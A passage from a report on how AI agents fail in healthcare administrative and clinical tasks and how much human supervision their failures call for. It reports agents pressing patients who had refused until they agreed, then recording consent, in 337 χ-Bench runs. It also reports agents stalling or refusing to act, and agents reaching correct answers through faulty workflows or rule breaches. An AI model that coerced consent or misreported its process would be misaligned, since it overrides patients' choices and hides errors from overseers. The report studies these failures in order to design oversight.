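| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent had the relevant facts but judged them wrongly |
| Workflow completion | 23.3% | The agent left out a required step |
| Stuck or gave up | 15.6% | The agent ran out of time, repeated itself or refused to act |
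| Policy compliance | 13.2% | The agent misread the text of a rule |
| Tool use | 10.7% | The agent used a tool incorrectly |
| Software fault | 1.0% | The test system crashed |
| Invention | 0.8% | The agent recorded something that the evidence contradicted or didn't support |

The shares are approximate. A language model summarized most of the failures, and a program then sorted many of the summaries by keyword. Each run received only one label, even if it had several faults.

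Some of the skipped steps look easy to fix. In one run, an agent preparing a request for shoulder surgery found all the information the form needed but saved the form blank. It then received a message that the request wasn't ready, and ended by recommending the next steps instead of taking them. Software can detect an empty form without a clinician's help.

Failures of judgement are harder to catch, and agents were especially likely to fail when a case should not yet have moved forward. Averaged over all 30 combinations, agents passed 37.8% of the prior authorisation runs in which they should have submitted the request, but only 1.6% of those in which they should have returned the case because documents were missing and 2.2% of those in which they should have obtained more evidence from the clinician who ordered the treatment. Similarly, on the insurer's side, when the correct decision was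 to put a request on hold, agents passed about 11% of runs that started at physician review and 2% or less of those that started at an earlier stage.

Agents were therefore worst at recognising that a case wasn't ready to go forward. In some of these failures, the agent may have stalled, which only causes a delay. In others, it may have submitted a request it should have held back, which can't be undone. Until agents do much better on incomplete cases, a person should approve each submission, or software should block it until every required document is present.

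### Consent from patients who had said no

In 337 of the failed runs, the agent got consent by pressing a patient who had refused. All of these runs were in care management, where 15 of the 25 simulated patients are set up to refuse at first. The definition of this failure category implies that all 337 runs involved those 15 patients. If so, agents got consent this way in about a quarter of the 1,350 runs with those patients.

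One patient with kidney failure and diabetes declined the programme, saying he was doing fine with his routine and every programme meant more paperwork. The handbook treats a clear refusal as final once the caller has clarified a few facts. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, instead kept redescribing the programme and asking new questions until he agreed. It then recorded that he was engaged and had given consent.

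The benchmark fails some care management runs in which the agent did what the handbook asks. To pass with a patient who refuses, an agent has to explain the programme openly, acknowledge the refusal and still obtain a clear yes without pressure. An agent that accepts the refusal and closes the case fails. Training an agent to score well on these tasks could therefore make it pushier. This doesn't affect the count of 337, which is based on how the agents behaved.

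Asking for consent meets all four tests of a fragile step. Agents often got it wrong. The later assessment and care plan depend on it, and an agent that wrongly believes it has permission may go on to ask about trauma or suicidal thoughts. The patient can leave the programme later but can't take back what they have disclosed. The failure is also hard to see, because the record shows consent and the transcript contains a yes, so only someone who reads the whole conversation would notice how the agent got it. A reasonable rule is that the agent may accept a yes from a willing patient, but must stop asking after a first refusal and let a nurse decide whether anyone should raise it again.

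### Newer scores

Newer models do considerably better on χ-Bench. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28 of the 75 tasks (37.3%) with a general written procedure. Claude Opus 5 passed 41 (54.7%) with the same procedure and an added checklist for each prior authorisation and utilisation management case. The checklists drew on the applicable policy and published standards, but not on the answer key. Opus 5 passed 72% of the prior authorisation tasks, 36% of the utilisation management tasks and 56% of the care management tasks.

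These results come from single attempts, so they can't show whether the newer agents are also more consistent. Johnson and Naimi had also used the same public tasks with the earlier model, and the checklists may work less well on new cases. They also found that a simple instruction to reread each entry and confirm that it had saved raised a weaker model's passes from two in 20 to four in 20, though this sample is too small to prove much.

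In other recent tests, the best agents complete about half of the tasks. The highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard for the HealthAdminBench benchmark is 51.9%, but Anthropic obtained that figure with its own set-up and says it isn't directly comparable with the published results. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the healthcare part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* with 48.3%. *InclusionMed* (2026) reran χ-Bench on 22 recent models in November and found that they consistently scored lower on this administrative work than on its tests of clinical work. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth for reasoning but twentieth for carrying out tasks, so a model's skill at answering medical questions is a poor guide to how well it will complete a workflow.

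### Errors that look like success

Most benchmarks score only the end result, which can hide a failed step. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checked the steps. It gave agents 126 data-analysis questions about individual patients, whose records included notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds from several hospital stays. Some scans had no label showing which stay they came from. The agent had to work this out, line up the data in time, run the analysis and submit its working with its answer.

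The strongest agent, GPT-5.6-Sol running in Codex, answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, but only 29.4% of its submissions were correct throughout. The researchers also looked for the first step that failed in 1,010 runs by two lighter models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each in five set-ups. In 899 runs, the agent submitted usable files and identified the right patients. In 840 of those, it then linked data to the wrong hospital stay or made a similar mistake in matching records to periods of care. These mistakes made up 83.2% of all first failures.

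The checks ran in a fixed order, so a run that failed to match records to hospital stays was not checked on the later steps. Those steps may also be weak, and none of the 59 runs that passed the matching check passed the check on the analysis. We also can't assume that the strongest agent is weak at matching, because the researchers left it out of this part of the study. They chose the questions partly for their difficulty.

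An error in matching records to hospital stays changes which data the agent analyses, so every later step uses the wrong evidence. Even so, the final answer can be correct. Of 194 correct answers from the lighter models, 111 came from a faulty workflow, and in 55 of those the first fault was in this matching step. A clinician who checked only the answers would have approved all 111. The step is easy to isolate, so the agent could list which scan belongs to which stay, and a person could confirm the list in a minute or two before the analysis begins. Better still, the hospital's software could label each scan with the correct stay when storing it.

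The same problem occurs in image reading. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlow-Bench* (2026), agents searched complete scans using standard medical imaging software and had to show where they found their evidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 out of 1 on lung scans when only its answers counted, and 0.03 when it also had to point to the right place. Some of the correct answers, such as the stage of a tumour, may have been lucky guesses or reflected what is common in such patients. For brain tumours, which are easier to find, the location requirement lowered its score only from 0.71 to 0.66. A radiologist who uses such an agent to examine lungs should require it to show the location, because a correct answer does not show that the agent looked at the tumour.

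Agents can also reach the right result while breaking a rule meant to protect someone. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on customer service tasks in six regulated sectors and scored the outcome and the required process separately. In healthcare, 19 of 140 runs reached the right outcome, and 16 of those 19 had broken a process rule. Few healthcare runs succeeded, the lowest rate of the six sectors, but the same thing happened in banking, where 94% of runs had the right outcome and only 6% also followed the process. Recording each step, as *MedHarnessBench* (2026) does for several existing healthcare tests, can reveal such failures, and a clinic needs the same kind of log once it uses an agent.

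### Gathering information and then using it

Gathering information is likely to be a fragile step, because every later decision depends on what the agent has found out. *ClinEnv*, the benchmark built from real hospital admissions, tests this step by having the agent question four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the patient's earlier records. The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, found 43% of the key facts on average. It found 89% of what the nurse could tell it but only 25% of the laboratory results.

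The system's decisions were poor too, scoring 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with what the hospital had done. It was much better at recognising the patient's condition (0.51) than at choosing medicines and procedures (0.17). Marking against the hospital's choices penalises some reasonable treatments, but this can't easily explain why the scores for treatment decisions fell from 0.21 at the first treatment stage of an admission to below 0.03 by the fourth.

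The benchmark's developers conclude that the main weakness in the later stages is reasoning, because the share of facts that GPT-5.4 found stayed about the same while its decisions got worse. Across all stages, finding more facts was almost unrelated to making better decisions. These results are reasonable evidence against information gathering as the main cause, but they don't rule it out. The share of facts found is an average over four sources, so it can hide a gap in an important one, such as the laboratory results a physician often needs to choose a drug.

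As the admission went on, GPT-5.4's queries rose from about four per stage to more than fifty but yielded almost nothing new. This makes the failure easier to detect, because a hospital could limit repeated queries and pass the case to a physician when the agent reaches the limit, without anyone having to judge the agent's reasoning. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the hospital would need to base the limit on tests of the system it plans to use.

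### A worked example: the call after an operation

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to phone patients a few days after knee surgery. The call has five steps, and the clinic has tested each one on simulated patients who all have a warning sign, such as a swollen calf that could mean a blood clot:

| Step | Success rate | If the step fails | Can it run alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity | 99.5% | Private details may reach a stranger, and the notes go in the wrong record | Yes, if software compares the answers with the record |
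| Ask every question on the list | 97% | The record has an empty field, and the agent can ask again | Yes, if software checks for gaps |
| Spot a warning sign | 80% | The advice is wrong and the record looks normal | No |
| Give the advice that fits the answers | 97% | The patient may do the wrong thing until someone calls back | Yes, if it uses wording that clinicians have approved |
| Write up the call | 98% | Staff may read an inaccurate note, but they can correct it | Yes, if someone checks a sample |

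If the steps are independent, the whole call succeeds 0.995 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.98 of the time, which is 73%. If a clinician checks every call for warning signs and raises that step from 80% to 98%, the call succeeds 90% of the time. Making the other four steps perfect instead would raise the call's success rate to only 80%, so the clinic gains more from putting a person at the weak step than from any improvement to the others.

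The clinician has to act before the agent gives its advice. A patient who hears that everything is fine may ignore a swollen calf for days, and a reviewer who reads the transcript later can't undo that delay. The agent could collect the patient's answers and say that a nurse will call back within the hour, or a nurse could join the call before it ends.

The 73% applies only to patients who have a warning sign. If 50 patients in 1,000 have one and the agent never raises a false alarm, about 91% of all calls would succeed without a clinician and about 92% with one. But the agent alone would miss ten of those 50 patients, while the agent and clinician together would miss one. A clinic that judged the checkpoint by overall success would probably remove it.

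To raise the step from 80% to 98%, the clinician has to catch nine of every ten warning signs the agent misses, in transcripts where the agent has already concluded that nothing is wrong. If the clinician caught only half, the step would reach 90% and the whole call 83%.

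## How much human supervision does a given failure profile call for?

A clinician can check an AI system's work before it reaches the patient, during the conversation, the next morning or once a month. In the example of the calls after knee surgery, a nurse who reads the transcripts the next morning may spot the same swollen calves as one who reads them within the hour, but overnight a clot may have reached someone's lungs. A clinic therefore has to decide at which step someone checks, how soon and how thoroughly.

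Several groups have published scales that could guide this decision. They rate a system by what it may do or by how much harm it could cause. A system's errors in tests do not change its level on any of them.

### What the scales measure

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by the actions they may take. A level 0 system gives general explanations, such as what an MRI scan is. A level 1 system reorganises information, for instance by extracting the medicines from a discharge note. A level 2 system advises on a particular patient but takes no action. A level 3 system is an agent that can draft an order for a scan and queue it for a clinician to sign.

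This scale is most useful to testers, because Ye and colleagues list what to measure at each level. At level 0, measuring accuracy and readability is enough. A level 2 system should also reason consistently, decline to answer when it is uncertain and rarely breach a guideline. At level 3, testers also check every tool call. But a clinician must sign everything at level 3 whatever the test results, so an agent that drafts one wrong order in ten needs the same signature as one that drafts one in ten thousand. The level is also a poor guide to harm. A level 1 system that omits a blood thinner from a list of medicines can hurt a patient more than a level 2 system that recommends an unnecessary scan.

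Xu and colleagues instead assign each system to a tier by the worst plausible harm in its intended workflow. Errors in R0 disrupt administration, errors in R1 misinform patients, errors in R2 influence a clinician's diagnosis, triage or treatment, and errors in R3 can cause immediate harm through a direct or urgent action. This rule is sensible before testing, when nobody knows how often the worst case happens, but after testing it leaves out most of what the testers learned. Of the two triage systems compared earlier, one missed five times as many emergencies as the other, yet both belong in the same tier.

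There is also little experience with the upper tiers. Xu and colleagues found only six pilots and six prospective studies among the 223 they reviewed, and no fully autonomous system. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, sets minimum evidence for each of three risk tiers, but 89% of the work it covers relies on benchmarks or simulation. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025 and concluded that health agents were working under near-total human oversight, regardless of how they were marketed.

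Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, offers the most detailed of these scales:

| Level | What the AI does | What the dentist does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing independently | Everything |
| 1 | Highlights findings or fills in charts | Supervises continuously |
| 2 | Recommends, for example, a treatment plan | Approves or rejects each recommendation |
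| 3 | Carries out a set task, such as guiding an implant drill | Starts the task, watches and can interrupt |
| 4 | Plans and completes several steps | Reviews at checkpoints and takes over exceptions |
| 5 | Diagnoses and treats alone within narrow limits (hypothetical) | Has little or no part in real time; an institution oversees the service |

Shujaat rates each task separately, so one implant system can be at level 2 when it outlines the anatomy on a scan and at level 3 when it guides the drill. He also considers whether a clinician can reverse an error, but his checklist ties reversibility to the level. It describes level 3 failures as partly reversible, although he elsewhere calls drilling for an implant irreversible. A plan for a series of clear braces might be at level 4 and still be easy to correct. Shujaat acknowledges that risk doesn't always rise with autonomy and that nobody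 has yet validated the framework empirically.

A more basic problem is that a system's level of autonomy partly describes how it is supervised. As long as a physician approves every renewal from Utah's prescription agent, the agent is at about level 2 on Shujaat's scale. If physicians only checked its work afterwards, the same software with the same errors would be at level 4 or 5. A clinic therefore can't use the level to decide how much supervision to choose, because the level depends on that choice.

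### Entrustment

Hospitals already base trainee doctors' supervision on their performance. Trainees first watch a task, then do it under direct supervision, then with a supervisor further away, and finally alone. Medical educators call this entrustment. It applies to one task at a time, so a student may take a history alone in one situation and need close supervision in another.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI and explains where the comparison with a trainee fails. Unlike a trainee, an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, isn't accountable for the result, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. An update can therefore remove a clinic's grounds for trusting the system, so the clinic needs to record which version it tested and test again after a change.

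Doing one task well is also weaker evidence of other skills in an AI system than in a trainee. A supervisor can reasonably expect a student who takes careful histories to call for help when a patient mentions suicide. One language model described earlier took fuller psychiatric histories than clinicians did, but usually changed the subject when a simulated patient disclosed passive suicidal thoughts. Entrusting a system with a task therefore requires testing it on each dangerous situation that can arise within that task.

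Patil and colleagues propose six levels of their own, but for teaching, from formatting documents to informing decisions about students. They order the levels by the consequences of an unsupervised error. Like the other scales, their scale doesn't account for how often a particular system makes that error.

### From the profile to a mode of supervision

A procedure that starts from the failure profile would take one type of error at a time, because the same system can need a signature for one error and a monthly sample for another. For each type, the clinic would work through five questions:

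1. Severity: what happens if nobody catches the error? If the worst credible result is a wasted hour, retrospective audit is enough.
2. Time until harm: how long after the output does the harm begin? This sets a deadline for the review. A reviewer who arrives later can help future patients but not this one.
3. Reversibility: can somebody undo the error before it does lasting harm? If not, a clinician must agree before the output takes effect. If so, live monitoring or a prompt audit may be enough.
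4. Visibility: does anything distinguish the wrong outputs from the right ones? If so, clinicians can review only the suspicious cases. If not, they have to look at all of them or rely on a check that is independent of the system.
5. Frequency: how many of these errors will reach the reviewers, and how many will get past them?

Each step of the workflow then gets the closest supervision that any of its errors requires.

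Supervision that looks strict can be too slow for urgent cases. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. That is soon enough for a rash but not for a stroke. Requiring approval before a reply is sent can also cause harm if an urgent message waits in a queue, so the system should hand emergencies directly to a person who can act.

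Frequency comes last because even a rare fatal error can't be ignored, but it determines whether supervision will work. If a system makes *e* serious errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of them, *e* × (1 − *c*) errors reach patients. If a system makes 40 errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, four reach patients, as many as from an unsupervised system that makes four. Reviewers may catch far fewer than 90%, so a clinic whose system often makes serious errors should fix the system or narrow its role before adding reviewers.

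Audits work poorly for rare errors. If a system handles 1,000 cases a month and makes a serious error in one of them, clinicians who audit 5% of cases will find such an error about once in 20 months, by which time about 20 have occurred. Audits are good for tracking common errors and noticing when they become more common. To find rare ones, a clinic also needs to look at hospital admissions, complaints and calls from pharmacists.

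Every clinician and every system makes some severe errors, so a strict reading of the first three questions would require prior approval permanently. The clinic needs to set in advance an error rate below which it accepts looser supervision. It should also ask whether the reviewer would do better than the system. In the study of unremarkable chest X-rays, the radiologists' original reports missed more of the notable X-rays than the program did, so requiring the same radiologists to approve each cleared X-ray might prevent few misses.

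The right level of supervision can also change from patient to patient. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting software flag a missing follow-up appointment automatically, with a log, while a clinician decides on any change of medicine. Handling follow-up is riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or worsening kidney tests. Control should also be tighter when data are missing. For example, the software shouldn't suggest a higher dose of a drug that can raise potassium if it has no recent potassium result. Nobody has built the framework yet, but a clinic could apply the same rule to any system that reads the patient's record.

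### Loud and silent failures

Reviewers can save time by skipping cases only if the dangerous ones stand out. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure whether they do for a model that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. An estimate of 40% or less points to a common form of heart failure. The model uses a heart ultrasound and an electrocardiogram (ECG), but many clinics have only the ECG.

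The researchers look for patients whom the model classifies correctly with both inputs but wrongly when one is missing. The failure is loud if the wrong estimate is close to the 40% threshold, and silent if it is far away. Suppose a patient's true figure is 35% and the clinic sends every estimate within five points of the threshold to a cardiologist. If the model estimates 43% without the ultrasound, the cardiologist sees the case. If it estimates 58%, the patient appears healthy and no cardiologist reviews the case.

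Bui and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data in which they made the ultrasound much more informative than the ECG. In all 12 runs, losing the ultrasound increased the average error more than losing the ECG. Yet the share of silent failures was about the same, at 31% without the ultrasound and 32% without the ECG. The input that matters most for accuracy is therefore not necessarily the one whose loss causes the most silent failures.

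The team also ran a model on 245 real heart studies from one US academic centre. Removing the ultrasound raised the average error from 10.3 to 18.6 percentage points. They had not yet measured how many of the resulting misclassifications were silent, so the silent rates come only from data they built themselves. Distance from a threshold is only a stand-in for confidence, and a model can be wrong and far from the threshold for reasons unrelated to a missing input.

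A clinic can still use the method to decide which estimates a cardiologist should review. If most failures are loud, the cardiologist can review only the estimates near 40%. If many are silent, that rule gives false reassurance, and the clinic needs another way to choose which estimates to review. The software can detect a missing ultrasound, so the clinic could require a cardiologist's approval for every estimate that relies on the ECG alone.

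In a related proposal, Ye and colleagues say a system should act only on cases where it can meet a target error rate and should hand over the others. They prefer a system that handles 20% of cases with 99% accuracy to one that handles 80% of cases with 80% accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the first system decides 200 and gets two wrong. The second decides 800 and gets 160 wrong, with nothing to show which ones. If those errors are serious, clinicians have to recheck all 800, so the second system saves them less work than the first.

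### Three profiles

Three failure profiles from earlier in the report call for very different supervision. The first two errors below come from the invented system that rates callers' urgency, and the third comes from the agents in χ-Bench that phoned patients about a support programme.

| | Misses heart attacks | Refers children with mild fevers | Presses patients who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or lasting damage | A needless visit | Loss of privacy and free choice |
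| Time until harm | Minutes to hours | The same day | Seconds |
| Reversible | No | Mostly | Not after the patient discloses something |
| Visible | No, the rating looks confident | Yes, a nurse sees a well child | No, the record shows a yes |
| Frequency | 4 in 1,000 calls | 120 in 1,000 calls | About a quarter of runs in which the patient first refuses |
| Supervision | Approval of "routine" ratings during the call | Retrospective audit | Handover at the first refusal |

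To catch the missed heart attacks, a nurse would have to confirm each "routine" rating before the caller hangs up. Urgent ratings don't need this check, since those callers see a clinician anyway. But most calls are routine, so the nurse would be busy nearly all the time and the system would save little work.

Most of the missed patients are women over 65 who report tiredness rather than chest pain, so a solution that takes less nurse time may be possible. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 callers fit that description and account for three of the four missed heart attacks. The clinic could send those 60 straight to a nurse and prevent those three misses. It would then have to decide whether one silent miss in 1,000 calls is tolerable. If not, the system should only set the order in which nurses ring people back.

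The needless referrals call for much lighter supervision, although they are 30 times as common. Clinicians can audit a sample and count the total each week in case referrals are filling up the emergency department. Prior approval might do harm, because a nurse who overrules referrals to save visits will sometimes overrule a correct one. The way to reduce the 120 false alarms is to improve the system or change its threshold.

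If the agent continues without consent, the harm happens before anyone can read the transcript, so the agent has to stop by itself at the first refusal. The clinic could also ask for consent in one call and do the assessment in a later one, so that a nurse could read the first transcript in between. The rest of the agent's work, such as booking the next call, might need only an audit.

### g-AMIE, a design for asynchronous review

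Vedadi and colleagues used the same kind of split in g-AMIE, the version of Google's AMIE that takes a history and leaves the advice to a physician. The physician can review the case later because the patient has no diagnosis or plan to act on yet.

The system, from July 2025, has three agents that run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first takes the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, asks the patient to confirm the summary, and explains that a physician will see the transcript. The second, a guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. Vedadi and colleagues didn't think it was enough to instruct the first agent not to give these, because worried patients press for answers and a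 model tuned to be helpful may give them. The third agent writes the clinical note and drafts a message to the patient.

The physician edits and authorises the advice on a single screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The team designed the screen with help from ten outpatient physicians.

The team tested this design on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history by text without giving advice, and then write a note and a message. Experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

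| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs covered in the history | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, according to an AI judge | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message authorised, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

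These are good results for the history and the draft, but the review added less than one might expect. The independent raters thought the physicians' edits to g-AMIE's cases improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The edits tended to improve follow-up advice but weaken the choice of tests. Vedadi and colleagues point out that g-AMIE's diagnoses started from a high level, so some of the decline might be regression to the mean. The reviewers also had no special training for the task, and some of their edits added safety advice that the ratings may not have captured.

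The reviewers caught some errors that could have mattered. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered facts about as often as the clinicians' notes did. One g-AMIE note left out a pain in the upper right abdomen, which led the system to rate an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Reviewers couldn't have noticed this from the note alone, but they had the transcript on the same screen, and the team found that they consistently corrected such errors. This is a reason to show reviewers the original evidence as well as the system's summary.

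Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to clinicians, who normally link their questions to a diagnosis and had never worked under the rule against giving advice. A single rater judged whether each conversation contained advice, although three raters agreed on only 80% of replies when they labelled earlier AMIE conversations. The 60 acted scenarios are too few to reveal a rare but fatal error. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

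The reviewing physicians also wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. Escalation matters because the rule against individual advice, taken literally, would stop g-AMIE from telling a patient with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance, so a real service would need an exception for emergencies. With that exception, the design suits serious, silent errors whose harm develops over days, so the patient can safely wait for a physician.

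### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't require a clinician to approve every medical output, so oversight could range from prior approval to an audit.

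Hospitals that use a high-risk system have their own duties. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, they must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey for the European Commission, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

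*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, calls oversight formal if the workflow merely contains a review step. It calls oversight meaningful only if a competent reviewer has enough time and information to evaluate the output and doesn't routinely accept it. A physician who signs 200 notes in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to evaluate it.

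These duties start on different dates for different types of system. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the second date to August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and manufacturers should check the latest amended text before planning around these dates. The EU's separate rules on medical devices apply in the meantime.

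The Act classifies systems by purpose, not by measured errors. Dennstädt and colleagues give a patient triage algorithm as an example of high risk, and a symptom checker on a hospital's website as an example of limited risk, which mainly has to disclose that it is an AI. Yet either system causes the same harm if it reassures someone who is having a heart attack.

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without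 relying mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, so developers unsure whether their software is exempt need that version, not the 2022 one.

Software that gives triage advice directly to patients and software that reads X-rays don't qualify for this exemption. A system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor may qualify if it explains its reasons. That condition is weaker than it looks, because an explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, as the tests by Bolla and colleagues suggest. Exempt software can reach clinicians without FDA review of its error rates, so a hospital that buys it has to measure the failure profile itself.

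## Do human supervisors catch the errors they are there to catch?

A failure profile shows how often a system goes wrong, but the benefit of supervision also depends on how often reviewers notice the errors and how often they reject correct output. Researchers have measured both, often by deliberately showing clinicians faulty AI advice.

### Experiments with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the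 six cases.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty ones. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the faulty-advice group. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the faulty advice lowered top-diagnosis accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other three.

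NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some avoided its errors by not asking. A reviewer who has to read every output can't avoid errors that way. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it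 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Other studies also suggest that junior staff are most likely to accept an AI system's mistakes, even though checking its output can look like routine work for them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training was strongly protective, although the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

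Explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch an AI's errors. In a trial described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians diagnosing patients with breathing problems were right 73% of the time alone, 75.9% with an AI's predictions and 77.4% with both predictions and explanations. They became less accurate when the researchers made the AI systematically biased, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its summary of the same trial that visual explanations didn't eliminate this effect. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

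Clinicians' confidence is also a poor warning sign of errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when using the tool, but their confidence didn't track whether the tool was right. A clinic that asks reviewers to refer only the cases they feel unsure about will therefore miss many errors.

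In routine review, people working through a queue probably have much less than the 12 minutes per case that the physicians in Pakistan had. That trial gave both groups the same time, so it can't measure the effect of hurrying. The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a usable product would be, in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI errors were rarer. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI system that was wrong in 120 of them, and they lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have misread some of those slides without the AI too. Still, the trial shows that a strong tendency to follow an AI's errors does little damage when the AI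 is rarely wrong.

### Which errors reviewers catch

The most useful evidence on types of error comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, a system that searches medical sources and answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

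In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who found the wrong answer convincing may also have been quicker to see support for it. Even so, the gap is large, and a citation helps a reviewer only if it really supports the answer.

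Reviewers also have trouble with errors they would have made themselves. The published counts imply that the physician and CORA were both wrong in another 44 decisions, and that none of these ended with the right answer. The physician may have taken CORA's mistake as confirmation.

Reviewers catch errors best when they can see evidence that contradicts the system. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was told to give a patient fluids because an AI system had flagged sepsis. He saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realised that her kidneys might not cope, and refused. A physician gave her a different treatment. g-AMIE's reviewers had the same kind of evidence in the transcript beside each note.

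An omission is hard to spot without such evidence. This seriously limits review because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. The table lists the remedies these findings suggest for each kind of error. These remedies are inferences from the experiments, and nobody has compared them directly.

| Error in the failure profile | Does a plain read-through work? | What to add |
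|---|---|---|
| Contradicts something the reviewer can see | Often | The original transcript, image or record beside the output |
| Wrong, with a source that seems to support it | Poorly | A separate check of whether the source supports the claim |
| Leaves out a question or a treatment | Probably poorly | A fixed checklist, which software can apply |
| One that the reviewer would also make | Hardly at all | A specialist, or a test that settles the question |

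### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct output. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and makes 200 dangerous errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them removes 120 and leaves 80. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 98 errors, for a total of 178. The 10,000 reviews have then prevented a net 22 errors. If the reviewer wrongly overrides more than about 1.2% of the correct outputs (120 ÷ 9,800), patients would be better off without the review.

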